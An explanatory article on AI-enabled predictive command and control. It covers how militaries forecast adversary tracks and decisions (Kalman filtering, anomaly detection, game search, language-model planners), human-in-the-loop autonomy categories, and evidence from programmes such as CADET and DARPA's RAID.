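# AI-enabled predictive command and control: forecasting an adversary and responding automatically

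## What predictive command and control systems are

Predictive command and control systems are military systems that use software to estimate what an opponent, or an opponent's weapon, will do next, and pass that estimate to the people or machines that respond. Most help commanders see what is happening or plan. A few, mainly defences against incoming missiles, fire based on the estimate without human approval. Military writers now discuss systems that would go further by forecasting an opponent's choices and responding to them automatically.

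Command and control (C2) is an older and broader idea than predictive C2. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adopts the US doctrinal definition, under which a properly designated commander exercises authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission, through an arrangement of people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Software is part of that arrangement and has no authority of its own, so anything it does automatically, it does under authority that a commander exercised earlier.

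### One incident, from radar contact to response

A hypothetical incident shows when forecasts are used. During a tense week at sea, an aircraft turns towards a warship and releases a missile some minutes later.

The ship's radar and a distant patrol plane each report the aircraft's position, speed and heading. People chose where to put these sensors, but nobody decides on individual reports. In the next step, called fusion, software compares the reports, works out that they describe the same aircraft, and gives it a provisional identity. An operator can dispute that identity if there is enough time and the display shows the reasons for it.

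The forecast step contains two different calculations. A behaviour forecast estimates what an opponent will choose to do. Before the launch, the ship's officers want to know whether the pilot will attack, and software might offer a probability based on past flights, the type of aircraft and the state of the crisis. A track forecast estimates where the missile will be over the next few seconds after launch, which depends mainly on how it is moving. A missile that covers 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. Radar can follow it throughout that time, whereas the pilot's decision to launch may leave no trace that any sensor can measure.

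A person or software then chooses a response. Before the launch, the captain decides whether to warn the pilot by radio, jam the aircraft's radar, turn away, ready the interceptors, or wait. Software may have ranked these options. After the launch, the choice depends largely on how the crew has set the ship's defences. In one mode, an operator selects the missile as a target and software handles most of the rest. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US forces, allows the weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in at the end, while the operator keeps the decision of which targets to select. In the automatic mode, software also selects the target, within limits that the captain accepted when switching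 the mode on. The interceptor then flies, the sensors record a hit or a miss, and the next round of reports begins.

In a 2016 speech that Shanahan recounts, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, divided this kind of chain into a sensor grid, a "C3I" grid (command, control, communications and intelligence) and an effects grid. He modelled it on Britain's air defence of 1940, which massed fighters against German bombers at the right place and time. Fusion, forecasting and the choice of response belong to the C3I grid. Work promised that AI would only empower people and would not make independent decisions on lethal force.

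The number of people involved in using a weapon varies widely. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, count three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage. A ship's gun in automatic mode may need nobody at the moment of firing.

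The usual terms for that difference are human "in the loop", where a person must approve each action, and human "on the loop", where the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. If a weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention, the human is "out of the loop".

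Pre-authorisation means a person sets in advance the conditions under which the system may act. It can coexist with supervision. The captain who switches the defences to automatic has pre-authorised them, and a watch officer who can still override them is on the loop. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, rejects the loop vocabulary because it implies a continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. On this view, human judgement comes earlier, when a person authorises force. That seems right for most of the judgement involved in a response measured in seconds. But the loop terms are still useful because they indicate whether anyone can stop the response once it has started.

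### The OODA loop, and White's three stages

The "loop" in these phrases is related to the more famous OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, described decision-making in conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, with feedback among the four. The popular version is about speed, since the side that completes its cycle first leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, points out that militaries, businesses and technologists have carried the idea well beyond its original setting. It is now a common frame for arguments about AI and tempo.

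Boyd took years to settle on his own version of the loop. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the Boyd blog Slightly East of New, he was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s and still described four steps in a line in 1989. He drew the fuller diagram in the 1990s, while preparing a last briefing. In the version in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the orientation box contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation back to observation and directly to action, so a practised person can act without a separate decision. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", whose results feed back into observation.

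In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) reports that many scholars consider the loop too simple, too focused on speed, unfalsifiable, and of little use for understanding nuclear brinkmanship or insurgency. Johnson replies that Boyd never meant it as a tested model, and that it works as an analogy for how commanders and their organisations adapt to the unforeseen. The analogy is enough for asking which parts of a commander's mental work a machine has taken over.

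White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argues that automation is turning the loop into a straight line in three stages.

In the first, recognise-decide-act, software merges observing and orienting into a single, near-instant step of recognition, but a person still decides. The F-35 fighter combines data from its radar, optical sensors and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. An Army programme overlays maps, drone feeds and thermal target markers on an infantry soldier's field of view, and Project Maven's AI tools identify targets in raw sensor feeds. White likens this to psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders seldom compare lists of options and instead recognise a familiar pattern and respond to it.

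In the second stage, anticipate-decide-act, software maps several branching futures so that the force can prepare for what an adversary might do. White's examples include systems that use past enemy movement, supply routes and terrain to estimate, days ahead, where the enemy will set up defensive positions.

White calls the last stage predict-act. Software calculates one outcome and gives it a confidence score, and if the score passes a preset threshold, the system acts without a human decision. White notes that weather models also have scores; the new element is that the score triggers an action. Boyd's fighter wins by completing the decision cycle faster than the enemy, whereas a predict-act system is supposed to win by forecasting the enemy's move and acting first. The forecast does not require any understanding of why the enemy would make that move.

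White holds that predict-act is already in the field, citing the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships, Israel's Iron Dome, and small drones in Ukraine that predict a target's movement and finish the attack alone under jamming. These examples support less than the definition claims, because all of them forecast motion. The air defences fire at something already in flight, and the drones complete an attack already under way. None of them forecasts an opponent's decision and acts before the opponent has made it. Forecasting decisions is a different task, so good performance at forecasting motion is weak evidence of how well software would do it.

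Some writers on the subject see no line at all. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), on the US Army's Mad Scientist blog, James Giordano and Elise Annett find AI entering every phase of Boyd's cycle, with persistent sensing for observation, data fusion for orientation, predictive analytics for decision, and autonomous systems for action. They expect the cycle to adapt continuously and to be spread across people and machines. They share White's worry about time, and use "cognitive compression" to mean an interval between sensing and acting so short that a person can hardly intervene.

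### Can faster recognition replace orientation?

In a long comment beneath White's article, a reader criticizes the first stage, where observing and orienting merge. Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, or focal point, because it shapes "the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act", while present loops shape future orientation (passage reproduced in Slightly East of New, 2014). If Boyd is right, a fused picture on a visor improves observation. It may get information to the pilot faster but leave unchanged, or bypass, the process by which the pilot interprets it and notices that an old assumption has failed.

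The commenter makes a similar complaint about Klein. In Klein's research, recognition includes reading cues, noticing when something expected is missing, mentally simulating a plan until it fails, and building a causal story. Software that classifies patterns may capture the first of these. The commenter adds that a confidence score reflects an orientation that engineers and institutions fixed months or years earlier, when they chose the training data, the labels and the assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

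Speed cannot make up for a bad orientation. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes an artificial contest in which side B has an inherently faster decision loop, but side A can monitor how B understands the situation. A holds the initiative, at least while it can use that advantage.

The commenter has the stronger argument about Boyd, but it does less to undermine White's description of close-in guns. Boyd's own diagram lets orientation guide action without an explicit decision, and with a gun, the engineers and the captain have done the orienting beforehand by deciding what will count as a threat in that stretch of sky. This works as long as conditions resemble the ones they had in mind. A forecast of an opponent's choice is harder to prepare for in this way. The same flight path can be a routine patrol one week and the start of an attack the next, depending on politics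 and on what the other side believes, so an orientation stored in a model may be out of date by the time the software applies it. White would probably concede much of this, since White attributes the risks of predict-act to acting on prediction without comprehension.

### Sorting the systems

Writers often discuss predictive command and control systems together, though the systems differ in what they forecast and how their output is used. A system may forecast an object's motion or an opponent's choice, and its output may inform a person, recommend a response, or trigger one.

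| | Informs | Recommends | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Track forecast** | Warning system after a launch (in service) | Missile-defence battery, operator approves each shot (in service) | Close-in gun; missile-defence battery in automatic mode (in service) |
| **Behaviour forecast** | Warning system before a launch; estimates of enemy positions (in service) | Planning aid (in service; more ambitious versions proposed) | Automatic pre-emptive strike (no publicly known system in service) |

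A missile-defence battery appears twice in the table because its crew can change its mode. The U.S. Department of Defense lets weapons in the top right-hand cell skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass if they are operator-supervised, defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, and engage objects rather than people.

A warning system also fits more than one row. After a missile is launched, the system projects its path and point of impact. Before launch, analysts and their software can only estimate whether an adversary intends to attack, using signs such as troop movements or radio traffic.

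Planning aids work with courses of action, which are plans that a commander could choose or that are attributed to an enemy. White reports that predictive software increasingly generates them for friendly forces, with explicit confidence levels. Shanahan expects AI to improve planning sooner than operations, and describes an optimistic scenario for 2035 in which game-theoretic models test hundreds of courses of action but commanders still select and authorise them. Yet a planning aid that already controls weapons through a network could move into the right-hand column with a change of permissions and no new hardware. Bondar and Mande expect that software will soon select targets without an operator in the loop, and they want the Pentagon to classify such software as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

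White presents the automatic pre-emptive strike as a danger in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, but names no programme to build a system that would launch one. Other systems act on expected behaviour by changing position or roles rather than attacking. In a US research programme, an AI-controlled X-62A test aircraft flew against human pilots and positioned itself by anticipating their manoeuvres. In Ukraine, software reassigns roles within drone swarms in anticipation of jamming. White wants the automatic part of any predict-act system to include defensive, non-kinetic or standby postures as defaults, which would make it more like these examples than like a pre-emptive strike.

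Systems that act can worsen a crisis in two ways. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended, as when an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires on an airliner because of a sensor fault. Inadvertent escalation occurs when someone acts intentionally but fails to foresee the effect on the opponent, as when a commander disperses aircraft to protect them and the other side mistakes this for preparation to attack. Recommendations can also cause inadvertent escalation, since a person who follows bad advice still means to act. A pre-authorised strike would be hard to classify, because nobody would have intended that particular strike, only the rule that triggered it.

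## How machines forecast an adversary's moves

Predictive command and control relies mainly on four forecasting methods. State estimation forecasts the track of a moving object. The other three help forecast what an opponent will choose to do. Anomaly detection flags departures from routine, game search works through moves and countermoves, and language models write plans that an opponent might follow.

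| Method | Inputs | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State estimation** | Repeated measurements of position; an equation of motion | Future position, with an error | The object keeps moving as the equation describes |
| **Anomaly detection** | Records of past activity; new observations | A score for how unusual the new activity is | Past records capture normal life, and hostile preparation looks different |
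| **Game search** | Each side's forces and possible moves; a score for every outcome | The best moves for both sides | The scores match what the opponent wants, and the opponent picks the best move |
| **Language model** | Orders, doctrine and reports, sometimes map images | Written courses of action, sometimes with probabilities | Patterns in the text the model learned from fit this opponent |

### Projecting a moving object

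State estimation repeats three steps: predict, measure, correct. The best-known version is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

Suppose a radar is following an aircraft and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only one direction of travel matters. The software holds an estimate of position and an estimate of velocity, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 50 m for position and 5 m/s for velocity. To predict, it multiplies velocity by elapsed time and adds the result to the old position. The prediction gets less certain as time passes, because even a small error in velocity keeps pushing the position further off. If the two errors are independent, the position error after t seconds is

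√(50² + (5t)²) metres,

which comes to about 71 m at 10 seconds and 304 m at 60 seconds.

Then a new radar report arrives with an error of its own, say another 50 m. The filter compromises between the prediction and the report:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

Here P is the squared error of the prediction and R is the squared error of the measurement. At 10 seconds P is 5,000 and R is 2,500, so K is two-thirds. The estimate moves two-thirds of the way towards the position the radar measured, and its error falls from 71 m to about 41 m. The filter corrects velocity in the same step, since an aircraft that is further along than predicted has probably been flying faster than estimated. The next prediction starts from the corrected position and velocity.

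The forecast and its error estimate hold only if the aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, as the equation assumes. If the pilot starts a hard manoeuvre at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, just after the last report, then ten seconds later the aircraft will be roughly ½ × 30 × 10² = 1,500 m from its predicted position, while the filter's error estimate will still be 71 m.

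Engineers have good but limited solutions to this problem. Frequent measurement helps most. In one second the same manoeuvre shifts the aircraft by only 15 m, so a radar that reports every second will reveal the manoeuvre within a few reports. Tracking software can also run several models of motion at once and give more weight to whichever best fits the measurements. Because physics limits how far the aircraft can deviate, software can use its speed and tightest turn to draw a boundary around every position it could reach in ten seconds.

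These remedies don't work for predicting an opponent's choices. The 1,500 m error came from a pilot's decision, which a more precise radar would not have predicted. Decisions follow no equation of motion, and the observation that would correct a wrong forecast is often the attack itself. They also have no limit comparable to an aircraft's tightest turn, since a commander who might attack tonight might also wait a month or open negotiations. An aircraft's position depends mostly on momentum over a few seconds but on the pilot's intentions over several minutes, so forecasting its track far enough ahead means forecasting the pilot's behaviour.

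Faster weapons increase the demand for behaviour forecasts. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2024), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, argues that the speed and manoeuvrability of hypersonic missiles will cut warning and reaction time. It concludes that commanders will rely largely on intelligence agencies to predict an adversary's likely course of action. The paper may be right about what commanders will need, but that need does not make an adversary easier to predict.

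### Spotting departures from routine

Anomaly detection starts from records of ordinary activity, such as ship movements, radio traffic or the vehicles at a depot. Software fits a model of what is normal for each place and time, compares new observations with it, and flags any that differ by more than a set amount. If a depot averages 12 trucks at dawn, with a standard deviation of 3, a morning with 24 trucks is four standard deviations above average, and the software alerts an analyst.

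The alert means only that the morning was unusual. The trucks may be there for an attack, an exercise or flood relief, and counting them cannot show which. The method can also miss real preparations, because a force that exercises near the border every month becomes part of the normal pattern. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, see a similar gap in pattern recognition generally. They want researchers to align the patterns with the enemy's objectives, and they warn that an enemy could exploit pattern recognition to deceive its users.

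The US Army is doing work of this kind. *The Army’s New Intel Playbook* (2025) reports that the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center in Pittsburgh is developing models that flag suspicious activity across several domains. These models differ from the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command already uses to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US military news story published by DVIDS, describes Maven recognising enemy vehicles and equipment in surveillance video. Recognition can establish that a column of tanks is on a road, but a forecast of where the column will go needs much more than that fact.

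### Searching moves and countermoves

Game search treats a conflict roughly as a chess program treats a board. The software lists the moves open to one side, then the replies open to the other, and so on to a set depth. It scores each final position and works backwards, assuming each side will pick the move that scores best for it.

Suppose a defender must post a single reserve in the north or the south, and the attacker can then strike either place or wait. The attacker's score is the value of the ground taken minus a penalty for losses, and waiting scores zero. With the reserve in the north, a northern attack scores −3 and a southern attack +4. With the reserve in the south, a northern attack scores +2 and a southern attack −5. The attacker can score at most 4 if the reserve is in the north and 2 if it is in the south, so the defender posts it in the south and expects an attack in the north.

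That forecast depends on scores that someone assigned. Suppose the +2 for the northern attack is 8 for the ground less 6 for losses. If the attacker's government wants its army intact for a later campaign and counts losses double, the score becomes −4 and the forecast changes from attacking to waiting. The forecast also depends on what the attacker believes. An attacker who wrongly thinks the reserve is in the north will attack in the south, the move the search rated worst. Game theory can handle uncertainty about goals and beliefs, but only if an analyst lists the possibilities and gives each a probability.

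Ballanco (2019), writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes two ways to build a program that predicts enemy courses of action. The first is to train it on records of past engagements. The Army had data from about fifty rotations at its National Training Center, possibly too few, and the data tracked vehicles but not soldiers on foot. (The enemy there is also played by American troops, so even a program that fit the data perfectly would only describe how those troops fight.) The second is to have the program play an Army simulation against itself millions of times. This would need fewer records, but the simulation has no clear rules for winning, so programmers would have to reward the program for goals such as destroying forces or seizing key terrain. The program might become very good at pursuing those goals, but they may not be the adversary's.

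Battle is also harder to search than chess or Go. By Ballanco's figures, chess offers about 35 moves a turn and Go about 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. In USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), the computer scientist Paul Cohen points out that chess pieces stay still for long intervals and then move instantly, in full view of both players. Military units move continuously and often out of sight, so it is unclear even what should count as a position.

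Kott and Ownby call the wider task adversarial reasoning, which they define as computational approaches to "inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions". They divide it into recognising the enemy's intent and plan, discovering deception, and forming a strategy that allows for countermoves. Game theory helps mainly with strategy. For the other parts, they look to cognitive modelling, AI planning, control theory and machine learning. They would also take into account the enemy's doctrine, training, culture and biases, and its view of friendly strengths and intentions.

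Game search can be useful even without knowing how the attacker thinks. If the scores are right, posting the reserve in the south limits the attacker to a gain of 2 whatever the attacker does, and a cautious commander may want this guarantee. But it is not a forecast of what the attacker will do. Kott and Ownby note that culture, doctrine and psychology can make an enemy's most likely course of action very different from its most dangerous one, meaning the one that is theoretically best for the enemy. Search finds the most dangerous course, but a predict-act system would need an estimate of how likely that course is.

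### CADET and Deep Green

The US Army funded CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), a program that estimated enemy reactions. Development began in 1996, well before the current wave of AI. An officer entered a sketch and a short statement of a brigade's plan, typically containing 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions, assigned units and times to them, and estimated routes, losses and supplies, all in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

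Staff could enter likely enemy actions into CADET, which then added reactions and counteractions using rules based on expert knowledge. For example, when one friendly unit was due to pass through another's lines, CADET looked for enemy artillery within range, added an enemy bombardment to the plan, and then added a friendly response.

Kott and Ownby describe a blind test in which nine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing which came from human staffs and which from CADET. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staffs 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference. A CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of a person's time, including light editing by a retired officer, while a manual plan took about 16 hours. The test is good evidence that CADET saved labour, but it provides little evidence of how well CADET forecast an enemy's moves, because the judges graded plans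 on paper and there was no enemy who could act differently from the one in the plan.

CADET planned backwards from key events that the officer had already put in the sketch, and filled in the details of a battle the officer had imagined. It did not look ahead, although its plans seemed to counter enemy actions several moves in advance and the judges never criticised it for paying too little attention to the enemy. Kott and Ownby call this apparent foresight largely an illusion. CADET also could not represent deception, emotion or the way an enemy's headquarters makes decisions. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called RAID to work on anticipating enemy actions during a battle.

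Deep Green, a later DARPA programme, tried to add the missing ability to look ahead. Under the agency's plan, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, the commander would sketch options for all sides, and a fast combat model named Blitzkrieg would use them to generate a graph of many possible futures. During the operation, a component named Crystal Ball would use incoming reports to update the likelihood of each future, remove those that had become improbable, and prompt the commander to prepare options for those becoming more likely. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reported that the software would run inside existing Army battle command systems.

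Cohen's group at the University of Southern California built part of the search and tried it on a simple digital war game. The program projected units' movements to the next point where the units would interfere with each other or reach their goals. It treated that as a decision point and warned the player of any threat in time to change plans. But it relied on a person to forecast the opponent's moves. USC Viterbi reports that the player first had to enter the opponent's expected actions, either as a list or as simple instructions such as moving away from approaching pieces.

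DARPA acknowledged in its plan that field commanders generally did not want machine-generated courses of action. It expected the first machine options to be "clever mutations" of human ones. The contracts Defense Industry Daily lists were for research and development and ran only to July 2009.

### Language models as planners

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can write a plan the same way it writes anything else. This avoids much of the work that CADET's builders had to do to encode military knowledge by hand. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes the usual steps. Software puts excerpts from doctrine into the model's prompt, along with text and images describing the mission. The model proposes courses of action within seconds, a commander comments on them, and the model revises them until the commander approves one. Goecks compared COA-GPT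 with a human expert and with programs that had learned by trial and error, using a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II.

COA-GPT plans the actions of friendly forces and is still experimental. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), researchers took it to Fort Irwin in California in July 2026 for the Project Convergence Capstone 6 exercise. They are studying how soldiers convey intent to such software, for instance by drawing on a shared map.

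Col. Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried language models for planning but did not use AI to develop courses of action. The brigade spent a year building AI into its staff work before an exercise in April 2026. AI helped it issue a warning order in under half an hour and process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," Bell said, as Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports. Bell thought AI could test a course of action that people had already devised. This is one commander's judgement of one set of tools, and newer models may do better, but it comes from use in a demanding exercise.

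Researchers are trying to compensate for language models' weaknesses in planning by adding a simulator. *IFPV* (2026) argues that these models invent unsupported content and that real battlefields involve terrain, weapon ranges and ammunition as well as text. Its system uses several language-model agents to draft a plan, then tests the plan in a simulation with an active opponent. Mission success was 19.4% better than with a model that planned in a single step. A simulator can detect physically impossible moves, but it can't establish that the simulated opponent has the same goals as the real one.

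A language model that writes fluently about an enemy may not be able to infer the enemy's motives. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), which proposes a test of strategic reasoning for language models, divides forecasting into inferring an opponent's traits from its behaviour and then predicting its next action from those traits. Different motives can lead to the same action, so the evidence may fit several opponents equally well. The paper suggests that pattern-matching on text may help more with the first step than the second, which requires simulating how the opponent would respond in new circumstances. Researchers had done little to test either step when the paper appeared.

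### Aids for forecasting enemy courses of action

Ballanco's 2019 War Room article opens with a fictional Army forecasting tool, the Enemy Course of Action Analysis Tool (ECAAT). A Captain Tran marks an area on a map, enters the size of the enemy force, and selects "defend" as its mission. ECAAT instantly shows the most likely enemy positions in bright red and less likely ones in dimmer red. Tran wonders why the tool places three tanks where they can fire only 1,200 metres, when another position would give them 2,100, and then notices that dense fog is forecast. The article goes on to say that the Army had no automated tool of this kind at the tactical level, and that staffs worked out enemy plans by hand, much as they had thirty years before.

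A detailed design for something similar now exists, though only on paper. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a proposal from South Korean defence and university researchers, follow the four stages that human intelligence staffs already use:

1. Simple rules define the area of operations and summarise what is known of the enemy, the ground and the weather.
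2. Software overlays maps of high ground, roads, rivers, obstacles and likely approaches, and adds current weather.
3. A model that has learned enemy doctrine lays out a standard formation, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind hills. It adjusts the formation to the real terrain and then to actual sightings. Units that someone has seen appear in solid lines, and estimated ones in dashed lines.
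4. The system generates several enemy courses of action, estimates the likelihood and threat of each, and ranks them.

The system would then simulate friendly plans against the enemy's most likely course of action. A mistake about the enemy in stage three or four would therefore affect every later comparison, and Park and colleagues warn that imprecise intelligence preparation leads to flawed decisions. Their design also relies heavily on doctrine, so the dashed lines would be least reliable against an enemy who had just changed tactics. Park and colleagues are more optimistic than Bell, and hold that current AI can generate every possible course of action given data on routes, enemy dispositions and friendly assets. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Korean design uses separate software for terrain and does not depend on a language model to understand it.

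Some real uses have been in classrooms. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a one-day wargame in November 2025 in which an AI agent used doctrine and "enemy battle books" to produce the enemy's reactions. Officers reviewed its output each turn. The 32 students completed nine turns, compared with about two a day in games that use dice. The speed let them explore more possibilities, but Hauck does not report that anyone checked the reactions against what a real enemy had done.

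The closest real counterpart to Tran's tool comes from the same college. A student group without an intelligence officer used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, to help decide which of five enemy courses of action was under way. According to *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), the group loaded the scenario documents, gave the model instructions on staff procedure, and fed it 40 scripted reports one at a time. By the end, Claude assigned a probability of 60–65% to an envelopment at Lop Buri in Thailand and 30–35% to an attack at Tak Fa, with the other courses below 5%. The set-up did not tie these percentages to a formula or to past frequencies, so they are closer to an analyst's written opinion than to the error figure from a Kalman filter.

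The students gave more weight than the model did to bridging equipment on the Tak Fa route as a sign of the main attack, but they let the model continue with its own assessment as a contrary view. Noll and McConnell do not report which course of action the scenario's enemy was following, so the exercise does not show whose interpretation was correct.

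## How accurate forecasts of an opponent have been

A proper test of a forecast needs an opponent who is free to choose its own actions, a record of what that opponent did, and another forecast for comparison. The judges who graded CADET's plans had no enemy to check them against, and the students who used Claude worked from scripted reports. DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008, met all three requirements.

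### RAID's first experiments

In its 2004 call for proposals, *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, DARPA asked for an "automated enemy predictor" that would keep an updated picture of probable enemy actions in ground combat. The agency wanted a contractor independent of the software's builders to run the experiments, and said the results would decisively influence further funding.

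*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments, both from 2005. Kott was DARPA's contact for the programme, so this is an insider's account. Each game simulated about two hours of fighting in one square kilometre of a city. The friendly, or blue, side had 18 four-soldier infantry teams and five Stryker armoured vehicles. The enemy, or red, side had 20 three-fighter teams with rifles and rocket launchers. Blue had to attack a target, defend certain buildings, or withdraw to a rally point. Five experienced wargamers played red and could use any tactics they liked. When blue guarded four buildings, red sometimes attacked all four and sometimes only one or two.

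The same blue commander played each scenario twice, several days apart. In one game, a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts forecast the enemy's moves and recommended responses. In the other, RAID did both jobs, using game search and a model of the enemy teams' goals and emotions. The order varied, and nobody told the red players which version they were facing. Interviews afterwards confirmed that they couldn't tell. The battle paused every 15 minutes to give the commander a new forecast of the next 30 minutes. RAID took two minutes on average to compute each forecast.

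Commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. The score combined mission progress, enemy killed, and friendly and collateral casualties avoided. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, the average was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%. This usually means that two equally good sources of advice would produce a gap this large about one time in five, whereas researchers normally want one in twenty. The number of wins is no stronger as evidence, since a fair coin thrown 18 times lands heads 11 or more times about 24% of the time. The scores are consistent with DARPA's goal for this phase, which was only that RAID should match the staff, but they are weak evidence that commanders did better with RAID.

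RAID had a clearer advantage in forecasting where enemy teams would go. Its average distance error was half the staff's, and in some games it forecast the movement of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. Both RAID and the staff improved as the battle went on and the enemy's direction and destination became visible. Some of this accuracy probably came from forecasting moves already under way, which is closer to forecasting a track than a new decision.

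Neither RAID nor the staff did well at spotting deception. RAID identified four of the red players' nine attempted feints and the staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott say is not statistically significant. They don't say how often either reported a feint that wasn't there. RAID was faster than the staff at judging morale. The organisers had told some red teams to act out particular emotions, and RAID identified the demoralised ones 10 to 15 minutes earlier. In one game it labelled a team on blue's flank "cowardly", the blue commander chose not to reinforce the flank, and the team never attacked. A real unit's mood would probably be harder to judge than one that players had been told to act out.

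Two features of the design limit what the scores can show. First, both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit throughout, "much like a chess game", so RAID never had to find the enemy before forecasting its actions. Ownby and Kott explain that this simplified the problem for immature software. They also wanted to show that full knowledge of the battlefield does not guarantee success.

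Second, commanders using RAID had to follow its general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The score therefore measures the forecast and the recommended plan together, and a mediocre forecast with a good plan might have scored just as well. In interviews, the commanders said that RAID predicted enemy movements more accurately and that its detailed plans for their own forces helped them with timing.

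### Locating a hidden enemy

In the later experiments, described in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016), each side started with information on only about 20–25% of the opposing force. After that, blue received partial and potentially inaccurate sightings, while red could use concealment, ambushes, remotely controlled bombs and civilian spies. Each experiment consisted of 20 to 30 games, and the commander again had either a four-person staff or RAID.

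The accuracy figures from these games are about where the enemy was at that moment. They are estimates of the present and do not measure forecasts of the future. To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around every position where RAID or the staff thought there was an enemy unit, then enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the actual enemy locations. The radius at that point was the estimate's error. (They adapted this from a standard measure of a weapon's precision, the radius within which half its shots land.)

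By this measure, 33.9% of RAID's estimates had an error of 50 m or less, compared with 9.6% of the staff's. The error was 76 m or less for 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 m or less for 60% of the staff's.

This is the best published evidence in RAID's favour, because the gap is large and the conditions were much more realistic than in 2005. But the measure ignores the half of the enemy that was furthest from any estimated position, so an estimate with a 50 m error could miss several teams waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to cover 60% of the enemy instead of half could lead to significantly different conclusions. The recording method may also have put the staff at a disadvantage. RAID's log held a position for each unit at one-minute intervals, but the staff produced a new estimate only about every 15 minutes and had to enter it into a data-collection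 tool, so some of their error may reflect enemy movement since the last entry.

DARPA wanted RAID to forecast at least one hour ahead in its second phase and at least five hours ahead in its third, but Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for forecasts over those periods. Accuracy appears to matter, since *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) reports that commanders with more accurate estimates of the enemy's situation and intent tended to get better battle scores.

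Kott and colleagues also tried to explain why RAID had a lower error than competent soldiers with the same information. They found that staff members often applied a pattern or doctrine they had learned and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the red players were inventive. Staffs that collaborated more also tended to produce less accurate estimates, possibly because discussion used up their attention. In another DARPA programme, which tested command posts with plentiful sensor data, commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. These findings support using software to help staffs, but they also suggest that software could outperform a staff without being very accurate.

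### Two definitions of validation

Kott and Milks define validation in two ways. Let S be the true situation, S′ the software's estimate, and S″ the estimate from an accepted standard such as a group of human experts. The software's error is |S − S′|.

Under Type 1, the probability that the software's error is below an acceptable limit, δ, is above some minimum, θ: P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ.

In Type 2, the software's error is smaller than the experts' error with a probability above a minimum, φ: P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > φ.

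Kott and Milks chose Type 2 for RAID. They argue that Type 1 error depends on the sensors and the enemy's skill at deception as well as on the software. The same program might pass with good scouts and a clumsy enemy but fail with poor scouts and a cunning one. If the experts work from the same reports as the program, a deception should affect both estimates, so the comparison is a better measure of the software. This approach is sensible for developers who want to know whether their program is improving.

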